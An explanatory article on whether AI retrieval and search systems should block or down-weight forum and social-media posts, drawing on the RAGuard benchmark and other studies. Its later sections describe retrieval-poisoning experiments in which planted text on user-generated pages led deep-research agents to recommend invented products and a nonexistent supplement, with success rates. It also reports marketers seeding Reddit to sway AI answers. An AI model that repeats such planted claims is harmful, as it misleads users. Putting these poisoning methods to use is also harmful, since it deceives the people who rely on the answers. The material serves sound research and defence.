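# Filtering forum and social-media content out of AI retrieval: protection against misinformation and loss of viewpoints

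## Forum posts as evidence for AI answers, and the dispute over them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system looks up documents before it answers a question. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, can answer from what it learned in training, but that knowledge goes out of date and comes without sources. A RAG system searches for text that seems relevant to the question and gives it to the model, which uses it to write an answer, usually with citations.

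Much of what such a search returns is user-generated content, which people post without an editor reviewing it first, such as Reddit threads, product reviews, videos and wiki pages. Some designers block it or give it less weight because it carries misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims of fact, whether or not they are meant to deceive. Others want to keep it because it contains disagreement and first-hand experience that official and edited sources often lack.

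### How a RAG system works, and where a post can drop out

A retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that a system may search. It can be small and closed, or it can be the open web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed corpus of about 670 answers that experts wrote and editors approved. It belongs to Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The choice of corpus largely determines whether a system can use forum posts, since a collection of vetted articles contains none.

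With a closed corpus, the system prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text, then cuts the text into chunks that overlap slightly to preserve context; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole sequence. An encoder then converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. When a question arrives, the system rewrites it as one or more queries, encodes them, and returns the chunks with the closest embeddings. On the open web, a search engine finds the pages instead, and the model may run several searches in a row.

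Developers can shut out whole sites at the search step, which is called source blocking. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation gives them a list of up to 100 domains to allow or up to 100 to block. Its sample request concerns the use of semaglutide, a drug, in treating diabetes. The request allows five medical and government sites and blocks reddit.com, quora.com and wikipedia.org. (The allowed list would keep those three out anyway.)

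This kind of search is fast and rough, so many systems follow it with a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and rescores the chunk's relevance, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains. But a relevant chunk may not be reliable. A similarity search can score a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same subject similarly. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a score for the source's reliability to the ranking formula. This method, called credibility weighting, keeps the post among the candidates but lowers its rank.

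The system then removes duplicates and passes only the top few chunks, perhaps three to five, to the model. A post in sixth place is then as absent from the answer as a post from a blocked site, even though nobody decided to exclude it. Some newer tools leave part of this selection to the model. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lets the company's model, Claude, write and run code that filters the search results before they reach its context window, the text it has available when it answers. This filtering is meant to keep only relevant material, so whether a forum post is kept depends on what the model's code treats as relevant.

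Last, the model writes the answer, and designers can instruct it on which sources to favor. In its prompt for web search, Evrópuvefur told the model to prefer reputable and primary sources and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. A post can also be lost without any such instruction, because the model condenses many passages into one text. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a 2026 risk assessment of Google's AI search features for children and teenagers, describes how this tends to preserve points that many sources repeat and leave out dissenting studies and open debates.

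### Who published it, whether it is subjective, whether it is false

Arguments about filtering often conflate three properties of a text: who published it, whether it is subjective (meaning that it expresses an opinion, a feeling or a personal experience), and whether it is false. These properties often vary independently. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) uses parcel rates as an example in arguing for systems that preserve opinions. The texts below are invented, but a search for the cost of sending a small parcel could return texts like them.

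| Text | User-generated? | Subjective? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller accurately reports on a forum what the carrier charged last week | Yes | Yes | No |
| A seller copies the official rate table into a thread, correctly | Yes | No | No |
| A seller posts last year's rate as the current one | Yes | No | Yes |
| A seller complains on a forum that the rates are unfair | Yes | Yes | Not a claim of fact |
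| A newspaper columnist makes the same complaint | No | Yes | Not a claim of fact |
| An official-looking help page gives the wrong rate | No | No | Yes |
| An employee of the carrier poses on a forum as a happy customer | Yes | Yes, in form | Yes |

Personal experience doesn't quite fit this scheme because it is subjective in the sense used here but also a claim about something that happened. It can therefore be true or false, and a reader usually can't check which. A plain opinion can't be false in that way, though it may rest on a false claim ("unfair, because they doubled the price").

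New York City's business-help chatbot told firms to break the law, as Einarsson and colleagues recall, even though the city government backed it. Experts wrote Evrópuvefur's own answers, but nobody has updated them since 2013, so a sentence that was correct when written may mislead a reader in 2026. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, gives the example of a photography forum whose members advise on exposure times for shooting the northern lights. That advice comes from experience, and it is hard to think of an official body that would publish it.

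Forums supply plenty of false claims too. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old Reddit joke, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) mention in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. The joke presumably deceived nobody when it was posted, but it caused harm when an AI system repeated it as advice. Other posts are intended to manipulate. Companies that sell peptides, compounds that some people take in the hope of improving their health, spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence ChatGPT's and Google's answers, according to Koebler (2026) in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

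Of publisher, subjectivity and falsehood, the publisher is by far the easiest for a filter to detect, because the web address identifies it. Detecting subjectivity takes a classifier. Detecting falsehood takes a fact-check, and a system that could do that reliably would hardly need any other filter. Designers therefore use the publisher or the tone as a proxy for falsehood, and each proxy produces its own errors. Blocking forums removes an accurate post about last week's charge but lets through a help page that gets the charge wrong. Discounting subjective text penalises a columnist but misses a seller who states last year's rate as plain fact. A block list of forums also misses some of what ordinary people publish elsewhere. Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who planted an invented claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

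### Two questions about tax

Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon compare two questions: what the corporate tax rate is in the United States, and what small business owners think about the current tax policy.

The tax-rate question has a definite answer. Each further good document should increase the system's confidence in the same number, and a forum post that gives a different number is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues call this kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks with evidence. A designer who blocks forums for this question loses almost nothing, because the authoritative text is public and a forum can at best repeat it.

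A restaurant owner and a software consultant may hold opposite views of the same deduction, and retrieving more posts won't make them agree. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, meaning variation in the subject itself. A good answer to the question about small business owners' views describes the spread of opinion. A system that looks for the single best-supported position will report a consensus that doesn't exist, and a system that blocks forums and comment threads will lose many of the places where owners say what they think.

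Forum posts don't necessarily settle the matter, because people who post about tax are not a random sample of people who run small businesses. A decent opinion poll would probably be better evidence than a thousand threads. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the distribution of opinion from the corpus itself, which they concede may be a biased sample. Their contrast is therefore a good argument against having one policy for every question, but a weaker one for trusting forums as a guide to what a population believes.

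The harder cases involve both facts and personal accounts. The parcel question asks for a fact, but if the corpus includes a sellers' forum, a similarity search will return complaints about rate increases along with the official schedule and can't distinguish them. OpenAI's semaglutide example has the reverse problem. Blocking Reddit seems sensible for a question about how the drug treats diabetes, but it would also exclude the very accounts wanted by a patient who asks what the first month on it feels like. A developer who writes one block list for a whole application has to choose before knowing which of these questions users will ask.

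### The case for filtering and the case for keeping

People who favour filtering start by pointing out that anyone can comment on a subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums) or edit a wiki, as Zhang and colleagues stress. People can now make money by doing so. Marketers write web text so that AI systems will retrieve and repeat it, a practice they call generative engine optimization. The peptide sellers were doing this. An editor might have stopped them, but a forum's volunteer moderators may or may not do so.

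Supporters of filtering also doubt that models can interpret forum posts reliably. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a fact-checking benchmark built from Reddit posts, and describes models that mistake a poster's opinion for factual evidence. The person who gets the answer is badly placed to correct such a mistake, because an AI answer merges its sources into one text, whereas a list of search results shows which link leads to a ministry and which to a message board. Common Sense Media objects that Google's features treat forums and social posts as equal in authority to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research, even when the users are children who are still learning to tell the difference. A public body also risks its own reputation, because people who consult it on a contested political question rely on it to stand behind its sources. Filtering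 need not remove all disagreement, since edited news outlets are supposed to cover the different sides of an issue and some of the argument should survive in their reporting.

Those who would keep forum material argue first that some people are asking for it. In May 2026, Budaraju announced that Google's AI answers would preview perspectives from public discussions and social media, saying that people increasingly seek advice from others. Google said it would show more context with these links, such as the name of the creator or community. These labels partly address the complaint about merged text, since readers can see when a remark comes from a forum.

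Their other argument is that users may notice and dispute a false claim in an answer but cannot see that a filter has removed a view. Agrawal and colleagues write that opaque filtering makes bias "invisible rather than absent". OpenAI gives developers a list of every address the model consulted, which is more than the citations show, but the list omits pages that a filter kept out. Outside observers cannot see what was filtered either. In August 2026, data from Promptwatch showed a sharp drop in ChatGPT Search's citations of Reddit, and Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, reported that the common explanation did not fully establish the cause. Einarsson and colleagues are concerned about untrustworthy web sources but are also wary of restrictions. They note that scrutiny of sources can turn into editorial control, and they mention a lighter alternative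 in which users themselves limit the sites that a query may draw on.

An obvious worry about preserving viewpoints is that it gives cranks a platform. Agrawal and colleagues answer that they want proportional representation, meaning that a system shows opinions in the proportions in which they occur in a stated body of opinion. This would prevent a system from giving a handful of eccentrics half the answer. It works less well against the peptide sellers, who can enlarge any view's share of a forum by posting more, and it doesn't address false beliefs that are popular.

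Neither side applies its position to every question. Agrawal and colleagues accept that filtering out contradictory material is valuable in factual domains. Their accusation that Zeng and colleagues treat Reddit discussions as misinformation to filter out is only partly fair. Zeng and colleagues want models to reason through such posts, though they also suggest classifying documents by how subjective they are.

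### Minority opinion and minority group

Agrawal and colleagues list "minority voice erasure" among the dangers of ignoring opinion. The phrase can mean losing opinions that are rare in the population or corpus under consideration, or losing the voices of small or underrepresented social groups, whose members need not share one opinion.

Covering the range of opinion on a forum is different from representing the groups of people who post there. Suppose that most people on a sellers' forum oppose a fee increase and one large, long-established seller defends it. That seller holds a minority opinion but belongs to no minority group. Sellers who started last month may be scarce on the forum, and they may be as divided over the fee as everyone else. A system could then report every position on the fee without drawing on a single newcomer, or quote a dozen newcomers who all say the same thing.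 The formal objective used by Agrawal and colleagues has one term for the range of opinion and another for groups of authors, which in their forum data are sellers grouped by revenue, experience and region.

Whether an opinion is a minority view also depends on whose opinions are counted. Sellers who are content with the fees have little reason to write about them, so a view that most sellers hold could be rare on the forum. A system that reproduced the forum's proportions perfectly would then present it as a minority view.

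## How Reddit posts are labelled misleading in the RAGuard benchmark

RAGuard, the fact-checking benchmark that Zeng and colleagues built from Reddit posts, tests whether forum material makes an AI system less accurate. Every RAG system they tried judged claims less accurately with Reddit posts than the same model did without retrieved documents. A designer might well see this as a reason to block Reddit, but the strength of that reason depends on what the benchmark counts as misleading and what other material the systems had.

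### How a post gets its label

Earlier benchmarks used synthetic noise, meaning bad documents made up for the test. Zeng and colleagues wanted naturally occurring errors, so they used real Reddit posts.

Zeng and colleagues began with 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already checked. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They reduced these ratings to true and false, so a model's verdict is either right or wrong. Their retrieval corpus has 16,331 Reddit documents, about six per claim.

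RAGuard labels each Reddit post by its effect on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rather than by fact-checking the post. A post is labelled supporting if GPT-4 reached PolitiFact's verdict after reading it, misleading if GPT-4 reached the opposite verdict, and unrelated otherwise. "Supporting" refers to the correct verdict, so a post that debunks a false claim counts as supporting.

"Misleading" therefore means misleading to a model, which is different from false. Zeng and colleagues show two kinds of error that make the difference clear. In the first, a model takes an opinion for a fact. Suppose a candidate says that unemployment fell last year, and someone on Reddit replies that the economy is a disaster. The reply is a sincere opinion and doesn't contradict the candidate, but a model may count it as evidence that the claim is false. In the second, a model ignores dates. If a candidate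 made a claim about petrol prices in 2012, a post from 2019 can report the price at the local pump quite accurately and still lead the model to the wrong verdict. (Both examples are invented.)

A post containing misinformation could also count as supporting. For example, someone might make up a statistic to rebut a false claim, and the post would still push a model towards the right verdict.

Reducing PolitiFact's six ratings to two creates further cases in which an accurate post can count as misleading. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites Mike Pence's statement that American abortion law has more in common with China's and North Korea's than with that of Western European countries. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False", which suggests that it is partly true. A Reddit comment explaining the true part could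 be entirely accurate, but on a two-way scale it would still push a model towards the wrong verdict.

A different model would probably have labelled different posts misleading. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, gave nine models the same 100 general-knowledge questions with eight documents each, then removed the documents one at a time to see how each model's score changed. In 72% of the cases where a document affected at least one model in a pair, it affected only one. When it affected both, it helped one and harmed the other a third of the time. These weren't RAGuard questions, and true-or-false verdicts may produce more agreement. Still, treating a GPT-4 label as a fixed property of a Reddit post would be unwise.

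### What removing the posts would discard

Of the 16,331 documents, 16.4% (about 2,680) are supporting, 11.1% (about 1,810) are misleading and 72.5% (about 11,840) are unrelated. A filter that removed all the documents would discard about 1.5 supporting documents for each misleading one.

The corpus makes models less accurate even though it contains more supporting posts than misleading ones, and arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the claims right from memory. It then reads one post per claim, drawn at random from the corpus, and believes any post that bears on the claim. It will be right on the 16.4% of claims where the post is supporting, wrong on the 11.1% where it is misleading, and will rely on memory for the remaining 72.5%. Its accuracy is then 0.164 + 0.725*a*, which is lower than *a* whenever *a* is above about 60%.

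The threshold is 60% because about 60% of the posts that bear on a claim point to the right verdict (16.4 out of 27.5). A model that is right more often than that without the posts becomes less accurate if it follows them. Many models are probably above the threshold, since DeVerna and colleagues report that Hoes, Altay and Bermeo got nearly 70% accuracy from GPT-3 in 2023 on PolitiFact claims sorted into true and false.

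The table below compares three ways of treating the posts, assuming that a model answering from memory is right 70% of the time. The second column of figures assumes a better search that returns only posts relevant to the claim.

| What the model does | Accuracy with random posts | Accuracy with only relevant posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads no posts | 70% | 70% |
| Believes every relevant post | 67% | 60% |
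| Believes the supporting posts and ignores the misleading ones | 75% | 88% |

These figures are only illustrative. They assume that every model reacts to a post as GPT-4 did, and that memory is equally reliable for every claim. With random posts, a credulous model gains about three percentage points from a block, while a perfectly discerning one loses about five. Better search raises both figures, so how well the model reads matters more as retrieval improves. The last row is an upper limit, because no real model is perfectly discerning.

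### How the models and the human readers did

Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 with no retrieved documents, with one, with five, and with only misleading documents. Every RAG system scored below its own no-retrieval baseline. The models are now old, so their scores are best treated as a record of past performance.

Supporting posts are more common than misleading ones and could outnumber them in a set of five, but most of the corpus is unrelated, so the set would contain few relevant posts. Five random posts would include at least one supporting post about 59% of the time and at least one misleading post about 44% of the time. A model given five posts would often have only one relevant post to weigh against its own memory, much as it does when given a single post.

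The posts in the condition with only misleading documents were selected because GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict on them during labelling. This partly explains low scores in that condition, particularly for a model that interprets posts as GPT-4 does. The condition tests how far a model will follow a misleading document when it has nothing better, but it doesn't show how often a user would encounter one.

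Bad documents from other sources also mislead models. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a test on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. Each question came with only one document, which stated the most common misconception about it. Standard RAG answered 15.0% of the questions correctly, while the paper's own method, CDD, answered 62.0% correctly with the same documents. The paper presents this as a worst case rather than typical retrieval. The result suggests that some of the errors come from how a system handles its context, which a designer can change without removing any documents.

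Zeng and colleagues also tested Corrective RAG, one of these more careful systems, which grades the retrieved documents before the model uses them and tries to correct a poor retrieval. Like every other RAG system tested on RAGuard, it scored below its baseline. Corrective RAG probably struggled because misleading posts are usually quite relevant. They discuss the right candidate and the right claim, so a grader that checks for relevance is unlikely to reject them.

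In a small study with four people and 64 items, the human readers consistently did better than the models. This matters for filtering because it suggests that the posts contain usable information the models failed to extract. A person who reads "this economy is a disaster" recognises a complaint, and may well check the date on a post about petrol prices. However, the study is too small to estimate the gap precisely, since accuracy measured on 64 items is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. The participants were also judging claims as a task, and someone skimming a thread at home may be less careful.

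RAGuard's headline comparison is a net figure, so it also hides how many answers the posts changed. A five-point drop in accuracy could mean that the posts turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong, or that they did this to 15% and corrected another 10%. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) proposes isolating the harm by using only questions that a model already answers correctly without retrieval, then supplying clean evidence, misleading evidence or a mixture. Any wrong answer is then one that the evidence changed. But this design can't register corrections, because there are no wrong answers to correct, so used alone it would make every document look useless or harmful.

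### Newer models on the same posts

In August 2026 Zhou ran 13 models on part of RAGuard. Most, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were newer than the ones Zeng and colleagues tested, but Zhou also included a few small, older models for comparison. Zhou used 212 claims that each had at least two supporting posts, one misleading post and one unrelated post. Each model judged a claim first with no post and then with one post at a time.

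A single Reddit post changed whether the verdict was right in 16.8% of cases for the least affected model and 51.5% for the most affected, so newer models still respond to these posts. However, the figures include verdicts that became right as well as those that became wrong, and Zhou measured changes rather than overall accuracy, so it's unclear from them whether current models still do worse on RAGuard than they would from memory.

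Some of the changes are also noise. Zhou ran the test three times in total on 60 of the claims and compared the runs in pairs. Among cases where a post made a difference in at least one run of a pair, the effect differed between the two runs about 22% of the time. This figure ranged from zero to 66% across models and was highest for K3 and GPT-5.6-Luna. A model that gives different verdicts on the same claim and post will look easily swayed even if the post had little effect.

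Zhou's counts of cases where one post changed the result for both models in a pair also suggest which posts matter. Each claim had one misleading post and one unrelated post. The misleading posts changed the result 2,240 times and the unrelated ones 1,179 times. So posts that were no use to GPT-4 still affected other models about half as often as misleading posts did, although noise may account for part of this. Each claim also had two supporting posts, which changed the result 3,353 times, or about 1,680 times for each of the two. A supporting post probably has less effect than a misleading one because good evidence can't improve a model's score if it already has the right verdict, but bad evidence can still lower it.

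The true-or-false format probably matters too. Zhou tested whether pairs of models that tended to agree on which posts help and which harm for half of the claims also tended to agree for the other half. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect consistency. For misleading posts in RAGuard, the correlation was 0.71. It was only 0.10 in RAMDocs, a set of open-ended questions with misinformation among the documents, but rose to 0.59, with a very wide margin of error, when Zhou turned the questions into a choice between two answers. A model that can only answer "true" or "false" has few ways to respond to a dubious post, whereas one that writes a paragraph can attribute the post to a Reddit user and disagree with it. This makes it risky to predict from RAGuard how an AI search product would handle the same material.

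Deliberate deception is a harder test, and newer models also struggle with it. In one case in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence made GPT-5 more likely to accept misinformation as true and changed its recommendation. The paper also used 250 false claims from 16 datasets, some of them collections of Twitter rumours. Fabricated evidence did harm there too, even though GPT-4.1 could identify all 250 claims as false. Evidence written to deceive resembles a marketer's planted post more than an ordinary argument on Reddit.

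### Whether the result supports blocking Reddit

RAGuard compares models' results when they are given Reddit posts with their results when they are given no documents. Few designers face that choice. A system that searches the web already has news reports, official pages and fact-checks, and its designer wants to know whether adding Reddit makes the answers better or worse. RAGuard can't measure this because its corpus contains only Reddit posts.

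The effect may differ in a mixed corpus, for reasons that point in different directions. A good fact-check might counteract a misleading post, but it would also make many supporting posts redundant, because the model would no longer need a Reddit user to debunk the claim. Since only a few documents reach the model, a post could also do harm by taking the place of a better one. But bad posts may seldom get that far, because misinformation appears to be rare among the top results of ordinary searches.

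DeVerna and colleagues show that the effect of retrieval can depend heavily on what else is in the corpus. They had 15 models rate thousands of PolitiFact claims on the full six-point scale. Without retrieval, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight. Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it for Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a web page. Web retrieval therefore greatly helped some models from the same period as those that did worse than their baselines on RAGuard.

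This comparison is imperfect because the GPT models had often found PolitiFact's verdict. In 44% to 59% of their answers, they linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Theוproblem is worse in the result that looks best for curated sources. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, and the best model scored 0.90 with it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can use an existing fact-check. It is much less useful for designing systems to handle new claims, which have no such article and which people may already be arguing about on Reddit.

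RAGuard's baseline, which uses no retrieval, is also less suited to new claims. A model can judge an old claim from memory because its training data may include years of reporting on it, and perhaps the fact-check itself, but it can't do this for something a candidate said yesterday. Going without retrieval would therefore be a much less attractive option for new claims, although early forum posts may also be less reliable than later ones.

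A corpus of reputable sources isn't neutral either. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources GPT models cited tended to have high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences, even after they excluded PolitiFact. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, the search engine or the supply of reliable sources. Blocking Reddit would leave this slant in place and might remove posts from some of the people who disagree.

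RAGuard does not test how answers change when one source is removed from a mixed corpus. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) reports such a test for StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The model averaged 48.3 across a set of benchmarks with no retrieval, 52.2 with three passages from the full corpus, and 52.1 with StackExchange passages excluded. The forum posts therefore made almost no difference on average.

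That mildly supports the view that blocking forums does little harm on factual questions when other sources cover the same ground. The result doesn't carry over easily to Reddit, because StackExchange users mostly answer technical questions and exam-style benchmarks don't call for personal experience. The same tests also suggest that reputation can be a poor guide to a source's usefulness. Scores on the biology questions of one benchmark, GPQA, rose by 5.1% when the researchers left out "High-quality CC", a part of the corpus made up of web pages that were meant to be better than the rest.

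### What RAGuard recommends

Only 11.1% of the documents in RAGuard's Reddit corpus are labelled misleading in the benchmark's sense, and some of those may be accurate. Agrawal and colleagues claim that RAGuard treats Reddit as misinformation to be filtered, which has some basis in the benchmark's wording. Zeng and colleagues say they captured naturally occurring misinformation by building the corpus from Reddit, and a reader who saw only that statement could easily think the whole corpus was misinformation.

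There is less evidence that the posts are there to be filtered out. The human study fits the stated aim of getting models to reason through them, since showing that people can use the posts would make little sense if the aim were to remove them. The proposed classification by subjectivity could serve either purpose. A system could use it to tell the model that a post is an opinion, which would directly address the first of the two errors, or to discard every opinion, which would justify the complaint.

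Agrawal and colleagues have a better argument about what the benchmark scores. They surveyed 36 major RAG benchmarks and found only one that tests whether a system can bring together differing opinions. Nearly all the others, including fact-checking benchmarks of RAGuard's type, assume that each question has a right answer, and common measures of answer quality can't detect what a system left out. If a developer responded to RAGuard by dropping every Reddit post, the score would return to the no-retrieval baseline and look like an improvement, regardless of any views lost.

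This is hardly a defect in a test of factual claims, but it becomes a problem when a developer applies the result to questions about opinion. Someone who asks how voters reacted to a candidate's claim about unemployment would want to read the angry reply about the economy, because it is evidence of that reaction whatever its label in RAGuard. Many of the "unrelated" documents are also evidence for such questions, since a post can be useless for checking a claim and still express a view about the candidate who made it.

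It is unclear how well current models can do what Zeng and colleagues ask of them. Zhou's tests don't settle this, because Zhou switched off step-by-step reasoning for 12 of the 13 models and limited their answers to 128 tokens, about a hundred words. The models also received only the claim and the text of the post, with no separate field for the date of either, so even a model that reasoned well would have had trouble avoiding the second error. DeVerna and colleagues tested reasoning models and found an average gain of only 0.06 over standard ones, but those models worked from memory, without any posts. A fairer test would give a current model the posts with their dates, leave its reasoning on, and include other sources in the corpus.

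## Blocking user-generated sites altogether

### The glue answer and Google's response

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, repeated a Reddit joke as advice. They recommended about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to keep cheese from sliding off pizza. Fortune (2024) reported that a Google spokesperson at first played down such errors, writing that they mostly came from very uncommon searches.

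In *AI Overviews*, a statement from the same month, Google called forums "a great source of authentic, first-hand information" but admitted that some overviews had used sarcastic or trolling posts. It said it had made more than a dozen changes, including reducing the use of satire and humour and limiting user-generated content "in responses that could offer misleading advice".

That limit is narrower than a block because it depends on the kind of answer rather than the site. Google didn't say how its systems recognise an answer that could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search, which removes the whole answer along with the bad post. BrightEdge, a marketing firm, estimated that the share of searches showing overviews fell from 84% to 15%, though Google disputed the figures. According to Fortune, the glue answer still appeared at times in June.

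Google has since moved towards showing more forum material. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes stricter standards for sources on health and money, and an effort to withhold overviews where the web has little good information. But it also announces plans to show user-generated content in AI Mode, a more conversational form of search. The previews of public discussions that Budaraju announced followed in May 2026. Google then clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Later that month, Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* promised a carousel of posts from forums and social media for some searches.

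Google's current policy is therefore to show forum posts with labels and to act against spam. Neither May announcement about forum posts mentions the 2024 limit, so it is unclear how much of the limit remains.

### How a blocklist works

A blocklist gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose a developer blocks reddit.com, and someone asks how to cancel a cable contract. The system first turns the question into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn might become one search for herbicides and another for removing weeds without chemicals. Each search returns a list of web addresses, usually with a short extract from each page.

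The filter then reduces each address to its domain, so that a link to any Reddit thread becomes "reddit.com", and checks whether that domain is on the list. If it is, the filter discards both the address and the extract. The remaining results go on to ranking and then to the model, which normally receives no sign that any were removed.

The filter blocks pages by site without analyzing the text of a post, so it takes little compute and clever wording cannot get a post through. If the search engine applies the list of blocked sites before it picks its top ten results, other pages replace the blocked ones, but if the filter runs after the ten results have come back, the model gets fewer pages.

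Blocking user-generated sites also requires deciding which sites count. Zhang and colleagues used a list of eight: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) leaves out Wikipedia because its community has editorial policies. It also leaves out Medium and adds LinkedIn, Pinterest, Threads and X. Using either list would block a hospital's official YouTube channel but still allow a small photography forum.

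Small sites are hard to cover with a blocklist. Over 40 days, Xu and colleagues saw AI Overviews cite about 7,500 sites, more than half of them only once. A blocklist also cannot remove what a model learned from Reddit during training, or filter out a news article that repeats a thread.

### How much of the material comes from these sites

How much a block would remove depends on the system and the questions people ask. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. User-generated sites made up 14.2% of the pages cited in the overviews, compared with 49.9% of all links on the first page of results. Their share was lower in the overviews than in the search results for all 19 topic categories, which suggests that Google's systems already discount these sites when generating an answer.

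Most of the 14.2% came from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Reddit accounted for only 0.87% of all citations. A block would also remove a larger share of citations in some categories than in others, because user-generated pages made up 10.7% of citations on health but 27.4% on cars and 28.9% on beauty and fashion.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same thing for deep-research agents, which are programs that run many searches on one question and write a cited report. They tested three open-source agents and two commercial ones on 176 questions.

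| Agent | User-generated share of pages retrieved | User-generated share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible from outside | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible from outside | 0.4% |

OpenAI's agent cited a total of three user-generated pages across all 176 reports. It may exclude such pages, rank them low, or read them without citing them, and an outsider can't tell which. A low citation share is therefore weak evidence that forum posts don't influence an answer.

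These figures probably overstate what a block would remove from ordinary searches. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people want each other's advice and manipulation could be profitable, such as cancelling a Comcast contract, finding a good brunch or picking antivirus software. Reddit made up about 7% of all Gemini Deep Research's citations on these topics, about eight times its share in the AI Overviews audit. More than half the searches in that audit were about sport.

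### How often planted text reached a report

Because anyone can add text to these sites, Zhang and colleagues tested how often planted text promoting an invented product, business or service would get into a report. They did this by changing the search results returned to the three open-source agents, without posting anything online. They couldn't change the results for the commercial agents.

The first three rows of the table show results from altering a single page for each topic. The last row comes from a separate experiment on medical supplements.

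| Agent and questions | Agent retrieved the altered page | Report named the invented item | Report named it, among runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Co-STORM, 460 supplement questions | 21.5% | 10.0% | 46.5% |

The abstract's 38–51% success range for one altered page covers only the runs in which the agent retrieved that page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented item with one altered page, and 33–46% did with three.

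One page can affect so many reports because agents keep returning to the same sources. OmniThink, for instance, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison set. When agents were given whole Reddit threads rather than short extracts, planted text made up no more than 4% of what they retrieved, but the invented item still appeared in 18–31% of reports.

After an early version of the paper drew attention to the risk, moderators of a supplements forum said that people were already planting such material there, and the moderators changed how they ran the forum. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements, mostly compounds with little or no good evidence behind them, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a supplement that doesn't exist. It retrieved planted text for 99 questions, cited it for 97, and named the fake supplement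 in 46 reports.

One in ten is a worrying rate for advice about what to swallow, but it may not carry over to current products. All three open-source agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a better model might repeat planted claims less often. Even with GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked less often on some subjects. When Co-STORM had retrieved the planted text, it named an invented roadside-assistance service in 67% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. The simulation also left out moderators, who might have deleted the text, and it counted any appearance of the name as a success for the attacker, even in a report that questioned the compound.

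Blocking the altered sites would have prevented all of these cases, because no report named an invented item unless the agent had retrieved the planted text. A determined seller could still move to a site that isn't on the blocklist.

Blocking user-generated sites gives the most protection on the subjects where it also loses the most content. Agents retrieved altered pages most often on subjects such as dating apps and cancelling a contract, which people discuss at length on forums. On two more conventional supplement topics, building muscle and losing weight, the agents rarely used the same forum pages twice, and the planted text hardly ever reached them. A block would therefore remove little useful content on those topics and prevent little manipulation. The compounds in the 460 questions are a harder case, because forums carry a real risk of manipulation on this subject and there may be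 no authoritative page to use instead.

### The test of what blocking costs

Zhang and colleagues also measured what a report loses when sites are blocked. They ran Co-STORM on the 176 questions with and without blocking the eight sites on their list, with no planted text in either case.

| Average per question | Nothing blocked | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
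| User-generated pages among them | 2.1 | 0 |
| Entries in the agent's knowledge base | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
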